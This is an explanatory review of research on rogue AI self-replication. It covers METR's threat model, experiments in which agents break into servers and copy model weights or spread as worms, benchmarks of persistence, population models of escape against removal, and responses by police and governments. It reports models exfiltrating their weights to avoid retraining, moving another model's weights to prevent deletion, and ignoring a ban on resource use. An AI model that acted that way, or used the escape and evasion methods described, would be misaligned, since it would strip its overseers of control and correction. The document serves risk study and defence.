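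An agent can have a reason to hide even if it doesn't value its own existence. If its only instruction is to make money, a shutdown would end its earnings. Not every agent has to be disciplined, because if the clusters really are separate, a careless agent exposes only its own cluster. But an agent has to behave consistently for a long time to stay hidden, while it can make money from fraud that succeeds only occasionally. A model that tends to lose track of its instructions would therefore have more trouble hiding than earning.

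Some harm would follow automatically, because many of the agents would fund themselves through crime. Kinniment and colleagues point out that even unsophisticated threats become serious when enough agents carry them out, and they mention ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), blackmail, and paying people to commit crimes. The agents could also work on abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as designing biological weapons.

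In an AXRP interview, Barnes suggests that the world may be safe in various ways only because terrorists and rogue states cannot cheaply recruit large numbers of experts. A population of capable agents could remove this obstacle, but a person or an AI would still have to want to cause destruction. Fraudsters, whether people or AIs, usually have a reason not to, since they need a working economy. In the *Timeline*, other rogue AIs join the small destructive group over time. People persuade some of them to drop their safeguards, while others retrain themselves and accidentally acquire harmful tendencies.

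METR's strongest arguments concern the middle of the chain, where they can draw on an existing criminal market and existing ways of staying anonymous. They support the claim that competent agents could cover their own costs and hide, but they don't show that enough agents would keep doing so for years, or that a population living on fraud would go on to disempower anyone. In the earlier stages, a person's instructions can give agents a reason to act. The last stage requires either a person with a terrible goal and an effective way to direct the agents, or agents that acquire such a goal themselves.

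### Why METR gave a replication threshold low priority

Four months before the threat model came out, Barnes told AXRP that METR studied replication because it was looking for the *first* way AI models could become very destructive. Barnes did not think that most of the risk came from replication. An AI that can gather resources, leave itself notes and communicate with its copies needs less ability to do damage than one that works under constraints. A model that isn't dangerous with these advantages is probably not dangerous without them.

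In Barnes's main example, a small group of reckless people gets hold of a model and tells it to take over all the computing power it can. The model has no goal of its own to escape. The main question is when the damage would stop depending on the group's skills and resources.

By then, METR was focused on testing whether models could do AI research, using tasks that would take an engineer at a leading company one to a few days. Barnes considered this ability more of a warning sign than a threat in itself. If AI could greatly speed up AI research, any other dangerous capability might follow very soon, and anyone who stole the model might develop it quickly too. A threshold for AI research would therefore give warning of many dangers, including replication.

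Replication is also hard to test realistically. Barnes notes, for example, that an escaped AI might need to find criminal groups that will let it use their servers despite a government ban. Evaluators can't let a model deal with real criminals, and a simulation may be easier or harder than the real thing in ways nobody notices. The most realistic test might last weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

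This is a good case for spending an evaluator's limited time elsewhere, provided that the ability to do AI research arrives first or at about the same time, which it might not. A model excellent at fraud and managing servers but mediocre at research could replicate without setting off the alarm. People have been surprised before by which tasks are easy for AI, and Barnes makes the same point about tests in general.

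In its November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR still considered rogue replication alongside the automation of AI research, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement on both counts. But METR has shifted its attention towards AIs that remain inside the companies that built them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Wijk, who co-wrote the replication threat model, led the 2026 study of rogue deployments with Ajeya Cotra.

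### Is replication dangerous by itself?

Segerie argued in May 2024 that AI safety researchers were neglecting replication, and called for an international treaty to stop the spread of models capable of it. On this view, a replicating AI that can also adapt would take the world past a point of no return. The weights would be available for anyone to download, and removing every running copy would be far too expensive. Even if people removed them all, someone could start another from the same weights.

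After that, selection would largely shape the agents, as in the story of the agent that filled a server with its own copies. It would favour greater ability and a tendency towards self-preservation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that the copies best at evading detection, making money and resisting interference would displace the rest. The first agents therefore wouldn't need to aim to spread, because selection could produce that aim later.

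Segerie estimates a 60% chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control if AI achieves replication with full adaptation. Full adaptation includes the ability to hide and resist shutdown, so the estimate assumes that the AI has already completed some of the hardest steps. Segerie is less sure about the earliest replicating AIs and doesn't necessarily expect them to kill anyone. They may be stupid enough that people could stop them if they caused too much disruption.

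The main objection is that escaped AIs would have to evade the authorities while trying to keep up with AI companies that have far more chips and no need to hide. The larger they grew, the more visible their spending would be. Meanwhile, people would be deploying millions of other AIs, some of which might also be misaligned, on work as sensitive as designing the next generation of AI. Among AIs of roughly human ability, the deployed ones seem much better placed to do damage than the escaped ones. A replicating superintelligence would be terrible, but the danger would come mostly from its intelligence rather than its ability to replicate.

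This objection is persuasive against the idea that replication alone leads to takeover, but less so as a reason to ignore replication. An AI that can replicate may need only a moderate ability to improve itself before the situation becomes frightening, and evaluators would find it hard to rule out all the ways it could do so. Testing for replication could therefore be worthwhile as a cautious cut-off, even if replication isn't the most likely route to disaster. The two sides disagree partly about whether ARA is a threat itself or a convenient measure of other threats, and they can agree about nearly everything else.

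There is still disagreement about what happens if AI companies slow down. While the companies race ahead, escaped AIs with a small fraction of the companies' chips should fall further behind. But governments might one day stop or slow the development of more capable AI because it had become too dangerous, and escaped AIs would have no reason to obey. If they could improve themselves even slowly, they could catch up with the companies and make the pause less useful, or frighten governments into ending it.

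One reply is that governments able to enforce such a pause could also stop escaped AIs from getting chips. That would help, but companies could still be easier to stop than escaped AIs, even if stopping companies is harder politically. An AI company has employees, an address and data centres that inspectors can visit. It also depends on a limited supply of skilled researchers, whereas a population of capable agents would do the research itself.

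If escaped AIs can switch to newer models that they steal or that AI companies publish, they don't have to match the companies' progress themselves, but they depend on the companies for every advance. If the companies paused development, there would be no newer models to switch to, and the escaped AIs would have to make any further advances on their own.

Replication therefore matters most when combined with self-improvement or a slowdown. Otherwise, the most likely result is a population of agents that commits crimes and is expensive to suppress. The population could become a competitor under either condition, but only if enough of its agents put resources into improvement. An instruction to make money gives them a reason to do that only when improvement pays better than more fraud.

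### What happened to replication in safety frameworks

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list which model abilities would require stronger safeguards. Barnes told AXRP that the idea of organising these policies around red lines came mostly from METR, and that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. Replication was an obvious candidate for a red line because METR already had a definition of it and some tests for it.

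Autonomous replication didn't keep that position for long. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a set of stronger safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, reduced it to a "checkpoint" that a model could reach without needing ASL-3. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI also moved it from a "tracked" category to a "research" category in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, so it no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

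These changes fit METR's reasoning that most of the danger doesn't come from replication, but they don't mean that the companies consider replication impossible. A threshold is useful only if it leads to a safeguard that would otherwise be missing, so a company that already protects a model's weights for other reasons may gain little from another threshold that requires the same protection. Still, a company that drops the replication threshold is relying on its other thresholds to catch a model that is unusually good at surviving on its own. The timing is also concerning, because Air and colleagues reported in May 2026 that models could copy themselves from one deliberately vulnerable machine to the next.

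Some risk assessments still treat replication as a separate risk. One is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from February 2026, which defines replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the weights, the application code and the software environment needed to run them. This is much narrower than METR's rogue replication, because an agent could satisfy the definition without earning money or hiding from anyone. The report also raises concerns about agents that ignore resource limits, conceal their copying and spread across clusters without permission. In one of its test scenarios, the agent has to keep a service running under changing demand while an automated process periodically removes some of the machines' workload. An agent might copy itself there simply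 because it is trying to do the work it was given.

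## What tests of self-replication have shown

Researchers have tested self-replication many times since 2023, but they use the term for different things. In some experiments, a model copied a file of weights to another machine and started it there. In others, it only launched more instances of an online service, or copied its agent software but not the model.

Most of the evidence on self-replication concerns models copying themselves on instruction, and models have improved at this very quickly. There is much less evidence about whether they copy themselves unprompted, and hardly any about what happens to copies that someone is trying to remove. A model that copies itself on instruction might never do so unprompted, and a copy that starts successfully might not survive for long.

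### Copying on instruction

In the newest experiment, run in November 2026, Hintze asked nine flagship models to write a short program that trains a tiny language model to recite the program (*Self-Replicating Language Models*, 2026). Running the recited text then trains another tiny model, and so on. Five of the nine wrote a program that produced working grandchildren. So did two of seven mid-sized open-weight models, but none of the 18 models Hintze ran locally.

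The tiny models could do almost nothing except recite, so Hintze also had a small version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, teach its abilities to an untrained network. After about two days on a data-centre GPU, the new network recited the replication program almost perfectly, but on standard tests it beat random guessing by only about a third as much as Qwen did. Copying the weights file takes far less computing and preserves all of the model's abilities, so an escaped AI would have little reason to reproduce by teaching unless it couldn't read its own weights.

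In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could copy model weights. They told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there, along with its agent software. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The percentages below leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
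| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 (33%) |

GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33% to about 15% if refusals count as failures. The relevant figure depends on the threat. Refusals offer some protection against a careless user's instructions, but someone with an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

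In this test, only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents also copied Qwen's weights, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers, where the agents couldn't reach them. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could install a large model on somebody else's machine when it already had the file. To copy itself, Claude would first have had to obtain its own weights, which the test didn't cover.

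Air and colleagues also started a single Qwen agent on a machine in Canada and left it alone. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes there were working copies in the United States, Finland and India, each installed by the one before. Every agent passed on the original prompt along with the weights, so each new copy had the same aim and continued the chain.

The servers in these tests each had one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and the prompt gave the agent the server's address. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. A success rate of 33% wouldn't necessarily stop a population of agents from growing, because an agent can try again, but a failed attempt on a defended network might alert somebody.

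*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. The worm's agents chose how to attack each machine, using an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. In 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, in up to seven generations.

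In those runs, the copies sent their queries to a shared pool of GPUs, so only the agent software spread, not the model. Guan and colleagues tested full copying, including the model, separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They had built tools that did much of the copying, so the model mainly had to handle whatever went wrong. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall.

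These experiments have largely overtaken RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025. RepliBench covered getting resources, getting weights out, installing them on new machines and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, where a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This is a generous way to score. If the attempts are independent, a model with only a 6.7% chance on each one will solve about half of its tasks:

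1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5

This scoring is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can ever do something, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could do several such things in a row. RepliBench tested each step on its own. The Institute later reported that measured success at self-replication had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but because that score comes from separate steps, it is not the chance that a model would complete all of them.

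Separate tests can still be useful for comparing models. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful abilities and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three scores to get an overall score. They then compared the results with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases. The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, but the correlation for individual scenarios was only 0.57. Such scores may therefore rank models fairly well but be poor predictors of how a model will behave in a particular situation.

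### Copying without being asked

In the break-in experiments, people told the agents to copy themselves or spread. Air and colleagues report that the Security Institute looked for unprompted attempts in its evaluations and found none, even as models became more capable.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models and reported a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication in more than half. Each model had to keep an online service responsive on a managed cluster of machines while demand rose. The instructions didn't mention copying, but human engineers normally handle heavy demand by starting more instances.

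Zhang and colleagues counted how often an agent started more instances than it needed. Qwen2.5-72B did this in all ten of its trials. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed the problem in all ten of its trials without starting any extra instances, so the ability to replicate was a poor predictor of whether a model would start too many. The commercial models ran on their developers' servers, so even their extra "replicas" contained no new copies of the weights.

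In one variation, the instructions banned the agents from using the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini started new instances in nine of ten trials without the ban and in two with it. When Zhang and colleagues also threatened to shut it down if it failed, the number rose to three. They interpret this as a concerning tendency to ignore constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but one extra trial is weak evidence for that.

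The paper also reports that the Claude models obeyed the ban perfectly, but its figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 started new instances in every trial, with or without the threat. If the figures are right, this is the more worrying result, because the model ignored an explicit ban even when only the task was at stake.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives the fullest account of its harder test, in which an automated process kept removing instances of the agent's service. To stop the losses, an agent had to set up a separate service that the process didn't target. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed this in seven trials out of ten and DeepSeek-V3 in five, while 14 of the 21 models and variants never did. The report uses the same data as the second half of Zhang and colleagues' paper, so the two publications count as one experiment. They give opposite results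 for Qwen3-32B with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the test can't show whether reasoning makes agents more restrained.

The prompt told the agents to keep the service continuously available, so the researchers scored escaping the process as completing the task. The result shows that an ordinary instruction can lead an agent to get around a shutdown mechanism, but not that any of the agents cared about surviving.

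In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a new service that worked. It then checked the old one, found that it was still shrinking, and created another new service. It made surplus copies because it misjudged whether the job was finished. An agent could leave copies running in the same way without having any goal that involved them.

Experiments in which researchers stage a threat to a model come closer to testing unprompted escape. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Claude 3 Opus by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained the model on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes work by Potter and colleagues in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to keep that model from being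 deleted.

These results are compatible with the Security Institute's finding of no spontaneous attempts, because unprompted copying seems to depend heavily on the situation, and researchers designed these situations to provoke it. It is hard to know how often similar situations would arise in ordinary use, but even rare ones could matter for a model that runs as many thousands of copies.

### Whether the copies last

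*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest thing to a test of survival, though it involves no copying. It gave agents limited access to a machine that was already compromised and told them to keep that access. The testers then withdrew the original access, stopped processes, and restarted services or whole machines. Each agent had three attempts at each of 203 tasks. Agents succeeded in 27.6–44.8% of the tasks, depending on the model and the agent software. On 128 tasks with security controls switched on, the range was 5.5–13.3%.

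Most of the failures happened before the disruptions began. In the main test without security controls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol established a working foothold in 48.3% of tasks, and in 44.8% the foothold was still working after the last restart. More than nine in ten of these footholds survived. Reboots and revoked passwords don't seem to hinder an agent much if it has prepared for them.

The disruptions in this benchmark followed a script and the security controls were fixed rules, so it didn't test whether the agents could evade people looking for an intruder. The agents also often damaged the machine's legitimate work, which a real administrator might well notice. Chen and colleagues measured something closer to surviving routine maintenance than to surviving a takedown, although an AI on a neglected server might face nothing worse than maintenance for a long time.

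The copying experiments provide even less evidence about survival. Air and colleagues ended their chain at the fourth machine, while the last copy was still working. Guan and colleagues let their worm run for a week, but without active defences. They argue that disabling some machines wouldn't stop it, because the remaining copies could break into the cleaned machines again. This is a reasonable inference from the worm's design, but they acknowledge that their results don't show whether it could persist under active monitoring by defenders.

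The cluster test did include repeated removal of instances, but only from the original service. Nothing searched for replacements, so a single move was enough to escape removal.

Hintze followed populations of tiny models over many more generations to see whether they would evolve. Each model copied its own weights with small random changes. At the highest rate of change, most of the 100 populations died out because harmful changes accumulated. Twelve survived because a chance change had disabled the step that altered the weights. From then on, they made only exact copies and stopped evolving.

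This complicates the argument by Segerie and others that selection would steadily make escaped AIs better at surviving. If every copy has identical weights, selection could act only on other differences, such as better instructions, notes or hiding places. Hintze also leaves open what would happen if each copy kept training itself and passed on the results, which no experiment in the study tested.

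*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares the research on five classes of threat and finds the least on whether agents can keep an operation going and move their foothold without human direction. Most of the evidence it found came from the preliminary record of one incident and from proposed designs. None of the experiments described here ran a more direct test, which would give defenders several weeks to remove a population of copies and then count how many were left.

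### What has changed since February 2026

In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings, and that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress, and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also couldn't reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

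The worm that Guan and colleagues described in June carried an AI model with it in about two-thirds of their attempts at full copying, although it needed a machine with a powerful GPU. This made outdated a judgement by Bengio and colleagues only months earlier that AI models were too large and demanding for malicious software to carry.

The judgement about long operation also needs revising. The worm ran for a week without human direction. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents attacked a company from 10 to 13 July, until it cut off their access. Air and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task an individual agent can complete is doubling about every four months, whereas Bengio and colleagues used a figure of seven months.

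The worm kept spreading for a week because its software stored what each agent had learned, and other copies retried the machines that the first ones couldn't get into. It didn't need any one agent to stay on task for the whole week, and it kept spreading even though most of its attempts to take over a machine failed. The failure of single agents at long tasks is therefore less reassuring than it seemed in February, since a population of agents can apparently keep going for much longer than any one agent can.

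These later experiments don't show that agents can now pass identity checks or earn enough money to cover their running costs, abilities that METR's threat model requires. The copies in the Palisade and worm experiments avoided both problems by running on machines they had broken into.

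## Whether escaped copies can outlast efforts to remove them

There is no direct test of whether escaped copies would survive, but simple population models can at least show what survival depends on, and police have years of experience removing other self-spreading software.

### A race between copying and removal

Suppose that each running copy makes new copies at an average rate *b*, and that people remove each copy at an average rate *d*. Suppose also that these rates never change and that what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others. Biologists call this a birth and death process. If *b* is 0.10 a day, a copy makes another about every ten days. If *d* is 0.08 a day, a copy lasts 12.5 days on average. These rates are made up, because nobody has measured them for escaped AIs.

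If *b* is no higher than *d*, the population is certain to die out eventually. If *b* is higher, the population may grow without limit, but it can still die out early through bad luck. Let *x* be the probability that a population starting from a single copy dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either removal, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or copying, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). After copying there are two copies, and the descendants of both must die out, which has probability *x*². So

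*x* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *b*/(*b* + *d*) × *x*²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and *d*/*b*, and *d*/*b* is the correct one when *b* is higher than *d*. For *n* starting copies, the probability that the population dies out is (*d*/*b*)ⁿ. With the rates above, a population that starts with one copy dies out 80% of the time, one that starts with ten dies out 11% of the time, and one that starts with thirty dies out about 0.1% of the time.

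The expected number of copies doubles in about 35 days, but this average is misleading when there are few copies. Starting from one copy, the expected number after 100 days is about seven, but there is a 78% chance that none are left by then. In the other 22% of cases, there are 33 on average. Chance therefore helps defenders who find an escaped AI while it has one or two copies, but this advantage shrinks quickly as the number grows.

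Even after the number of copies starts to fall, defenders may need a long time to remove them all. If they raise *d* to 0.12, a population of 1,000 copies starts to shrink, but its expected size takes almost a year to fall to one. If defenders ease off after six months because the problem seems to be going away, the population could grow again.

Copies that pay for their own computing power must cover that cost before they can pay for new copies. Suppose a copy earns $30 a day, costs $24 a day to run, and needs $60 to set up another. Its surplus of $6 a day pays for a new copy every ten days, which gives the *b* of 0.10 used above. If its income falls by 4%, to $28.80, *b* falls to 0.08 and is no longer higher than *d*, so the population would stop growing even if the defenders did nothing new.

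Copies on hijacked machines don't face this limit, but the machines' owners have a reason to look for them. Stealing computing power may therefore raise both *b* and *d*.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

The figure for thirty copies is the least trustworthy because it assumes that people remove the copies one at a time. If all thirty use the same cloud provider or payment account, one decision could shut them all down. If there is a 10% chance that such a shutdown succeeds before the copies spread out, the population dies out at least 10% of the time, and having a hundred copies instead of thirty hardly helps. METR's claim that agents could run on separate, hidden clusters matters because, if true, people would have to remove the copies more nearly one at a time, as the model assumes.

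A large takedown that misses some copies is less decisive. If people remove 90% of a large population and then return to their usual efforts, the population takes about 115 days to grow back at these rates. If they remove 99%, it takes about 230 days. Such a takedown may be well worth doing, especially if defenders use the time to fix whatever let the copies spread.

Hardware would also run short. Suppose the machines within the AI's reach have room for 10,000 copies, and the copying rate falls steadily to zero as they fill up. With the same starting rates, the population levels off at 2,000, where copying and removal balance. If defenders raise *d* from 0.08 to 0.09, the population settles at 1,000. Scarcity makes each improvement in defence more valuable, although a stable population of 1,000 is extremely unlikely to die out by chance.

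Defenders would presumably improve with practice. If *d* starts at 0.08 and rises by 0.001 a day, it overtakes *b* after 20 days, when the expected population is only 22% larger than at the start. By day 100, the expected population has fallen to about 5% of its starting size. But the copies might improve as well, and if *b* rises as fast as *d*, the defenders gain nothing. The outcome then depends on which side learns faster, which the simple model can't predict.

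### Four levels of self-sufficiency

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe what an AI would need in order to stay in this race without human help. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and spends its own resources and needs nobody to keep it running. They divide the path towards it into four levels:

- At level 1, a person supplies the agent's accounts, computing power and money. It stops when that person ends the process or withdraws its access.
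- At level 2, the agent controls its own funds and earns at least as much as it costs to run. It still depends on one hosting provider or account, so shutting that down disables it however much money it has.
- At level 3, the agent can set up new copies elsewhere and pass on its memory and access to its funds. It can treat any single machine as disposable.
- At level 4, it can also change its strategies, tools and code when a platform changes its rules or a source of income dries up.

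To reach level 2, the agent's expected income must cover the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, making payments and retrying whatever goes wrong. An agent can complete a job and still lose money on it if it needed too many attempts.

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. At that price the blogging agent would roughly break even, but it might not earn as much the following week, especially if thousands of copies started blogging. On a benchmark of complete freelance projects, they report a 2.5% success rate for a leading agent. The benchmark dates from 2025, so current agents may do considerably better, but the result suggests that agents able to do isolated tasks were still far from able to earn a living.

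The levels don't have to come in this order. Guan and colleagues tested a worm that spread between machines without earning anything, so it had part of level 3 without level 2.

Who controls the money also affects how easily people can stop the agents. If all the copies share a wallet with their developer, the developer can cut off their funds by emptying it, but nobody can do this if each copy has its own wallet. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets, or a sort of tax paid to the developer, to appear first because developers will want a return. The first agents to support themselves may therefore have a human owner who can still cut off their funds.

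Qu and colleagues consider only agents with an aim set by a developer, such as long-term survival or steady income. They assume that the agents change their methods but never their aim. This makes the problem easier to analyse, but it means that the path to level 4 applies to agents that already have a stable goal.

Their condition for persistence is that copies must appear faster than people take them down:

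λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

If both rates are per copy, this is the same as *b* being higher than *d*. Meeting this condition makes survival possible, but a lone copy that meets it can still have an 80% chance of dying out.

If the rates are totals for the whole population, the condition can depend on how many copies there are. Suppose investigators can remove only 50 copies a day, however many exist, and each copy makes 0.10 new ones a day. A population of 400 makes 40 a day and shrinks, while one of 600 makes 60 and grows, so the tipping point is 500. A fixed daily limit seems more realistic than a constant *d* for a small team of investigators, but less realistic for automated defences, which can handle more copies without more staff.

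Some object that cloud providers and governments will stop such agents. Qu and colleagues reply that central control affects how common the agents are but can't rule them out altogether. That is probably true, but loss of control depends on how common they are. A few dozen that survive in neglected corners of the internet may never become more than a nuisance.

### A threshold created by working together

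The discussion so far has assumed that extra copies help a population only by giving it more chances. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, October 2026) adds the possibility that a larger group is also more capable. The paper draws on the Allee effect in ecology, named after a biologist who helped show in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. When cooperation matters enough, a small population dies out under conditions where a large one would grow.

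They count an agent as a member of the population only if it is running and can help to add others. Copying a weights file doesn't count, nor does taking over a machine with nothing running on it. In each round, a fraction μ of the agents disappears. If the agents work separately, each one succeeds in getting new resources with probability *q*, and a success adds κ agents on average. The expected change in a population of *N* agents is then

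change per round = *N* × (κ*q* − μ)

The population grows if *q* is higher than μ/κ, which is the same comparison between *b* and *d* as before. Its size, *N*, doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, because doubling *N* doubles both the gains and the losses.

If the agents work together, they make a single joint attempt in each round, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). Success lets every agent add κ more:

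change per round = *N* × (κ*p*(*N*) − μ)

Everything now depends on how *p* rises with *N*. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths by *B*, so searching deeper quickly becomes expensive. They assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, and that the agents share the work without much duplication. If a tested group of *N*₀ agents succeeds with probability *p*₀, then

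*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

The number β measures how much the agents gain from collaborating. The population breaks even when *p*(*N*) equals μ/κ, which happens at

*N*(critical) = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In one example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to break even. With a β of 0.035, doubling the number of agents to 32 raises the success rate only to about 12%. The laboratory might reasonably conclude that these agents can't sustain themselves. But according to the formula, they would break even at a population of about 463, and a larger population would grow even though no individual agent had become more capable.

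The exact threshold means very little because it is so sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the rest of the example unchanged, the threshold ranges from about 1,780 agents down to 88. Each fit used only three data points, for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, and the test didn't involve adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a consistency check.

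The same sensitivity could help defenders, because a modest improvement in removal could be enough to turn a growing population into a shrinking one. If defenders remove 50% more agents in each round, the success rate needed to break even rises from 20% to 30%, and the threshold in the example rises from 463 to about 21,000.

Several of the assumptions favour growth, including that machines never run short, that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, and that the agents coordinate well. Crawley and Tanaka relax the last of these in an appendix. If agents duplicate some of one another's work, the threshold rises to about 1,714. If a shared communication channel becomes a bottleneck, the threshold is about 550, but no population can grow unless β is above roughly 0.026. If coordination problems eventually make the agents less effective as their number rises, only populations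 between about 761 and 2,610 grow, and larger ones shrink back.

The equation is also limited because it tracks averages, while joint attempts are all or nothing. Suppose 10% of the agents disappear in each round and a successful attempt adds 50%. A success rate of 20% keeps the average population constant, but the typical population shrinks because a few lucky runs raise the average. A typical run needs a success rate of about 24% to grow, and reaching that rate takes about 1,900 agents in the example.

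Despite these objections, a test of a few agents can't show that a few thousand would be unable to sustain themselves. This matters in practice because developers already run large groups. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16. A rogue population that began as part of a large group wouldn't need to grow from a single escaped copy. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions, measuring how their abilities change, and re-estimating the threshold for each new model.

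### What happened when police removed botnets

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Emotet was one of the largest, and other criminals paid to install their own malicious software through it. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of its servers and used them to send the infected computers an update that removed Emotet in April. In November, another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on machines it controlled, and Emotet was soon sending malicious emails again.

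The takedown succeeded because the infected computers all took instructions from a limited number of servers. In the simple model, this means the police found a way to remove nearly every copy at once. Emotet came back because people still had the software, wanted to use it, and had partners who could distribute it, not because a few copies had survived and multiplied. TrickBot had itself survived attempts by Microsoft and the US military to disrupt it in 2020.

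The FBI and its partners removed Qakbot, another large botnet, from about 700,000 computers in August 2023, but by December somebody was sending out a new version on a much smaller scale. Both operations were worthwhile because they gave potential victims months of relief. But neither could delete the criminals' own copies of the code, and a takedown of escaped AIs would face the same problem with stored weights.

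Escaped AI models differ from Emotet in the hardware they need. Emotet could run unnoticed in the background on an ordinary office computer, and its makers didn't have to pay for the electricity. A capable AI model needs one or more powerful GPUs, which are much scarcer than office computers and expensive to rent. An owner who has paid for one is also likely to notice when it slows down. Escaped copies would therefore have fewer machines to run on and would probably be removed at a higher rate.

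A small agent that queries a model hosted elsewhere could spread much as Emotet did, but it would share Emotet's weakness, because the company running the model could cut off every copy. This advantage for defenders will shrink if smaller models become capable enough to run an operation on ordinary computers. Botnets also depend on people to write new versions and respond to takedowns. An AI at level 4 could do this work itself and might respond within minutes.

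### What governments could do

A government facing a small population of escaped AIs could start with fairly ordinary measures, such as asking cloud providers to close accounts or cutting off the AIs' sources of income. In its 2025 study of emergency response, RAND recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents and share information, including where computing resources are. It also recommends that developers hold regular drills. RAND considers conventional security tools essential, but they may not be enough. Detection still relies largely on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little independent checking.

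Working out who is responsible could also slow the response. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials advising the president after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack emerged as a key need because it would shape the international response. Countries have begun to plan for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, and that China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters.

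If the ordinary measures failed, the remaining options would be much worse. Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Such an AI would be far more dangerous than a population of agents that support themselves through fraud.

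The most destructive option would be to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the mainland United States with strong pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, the effect on computers is highly uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding can weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulses could also wreck the electricity supply that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that this approach may not be viable.

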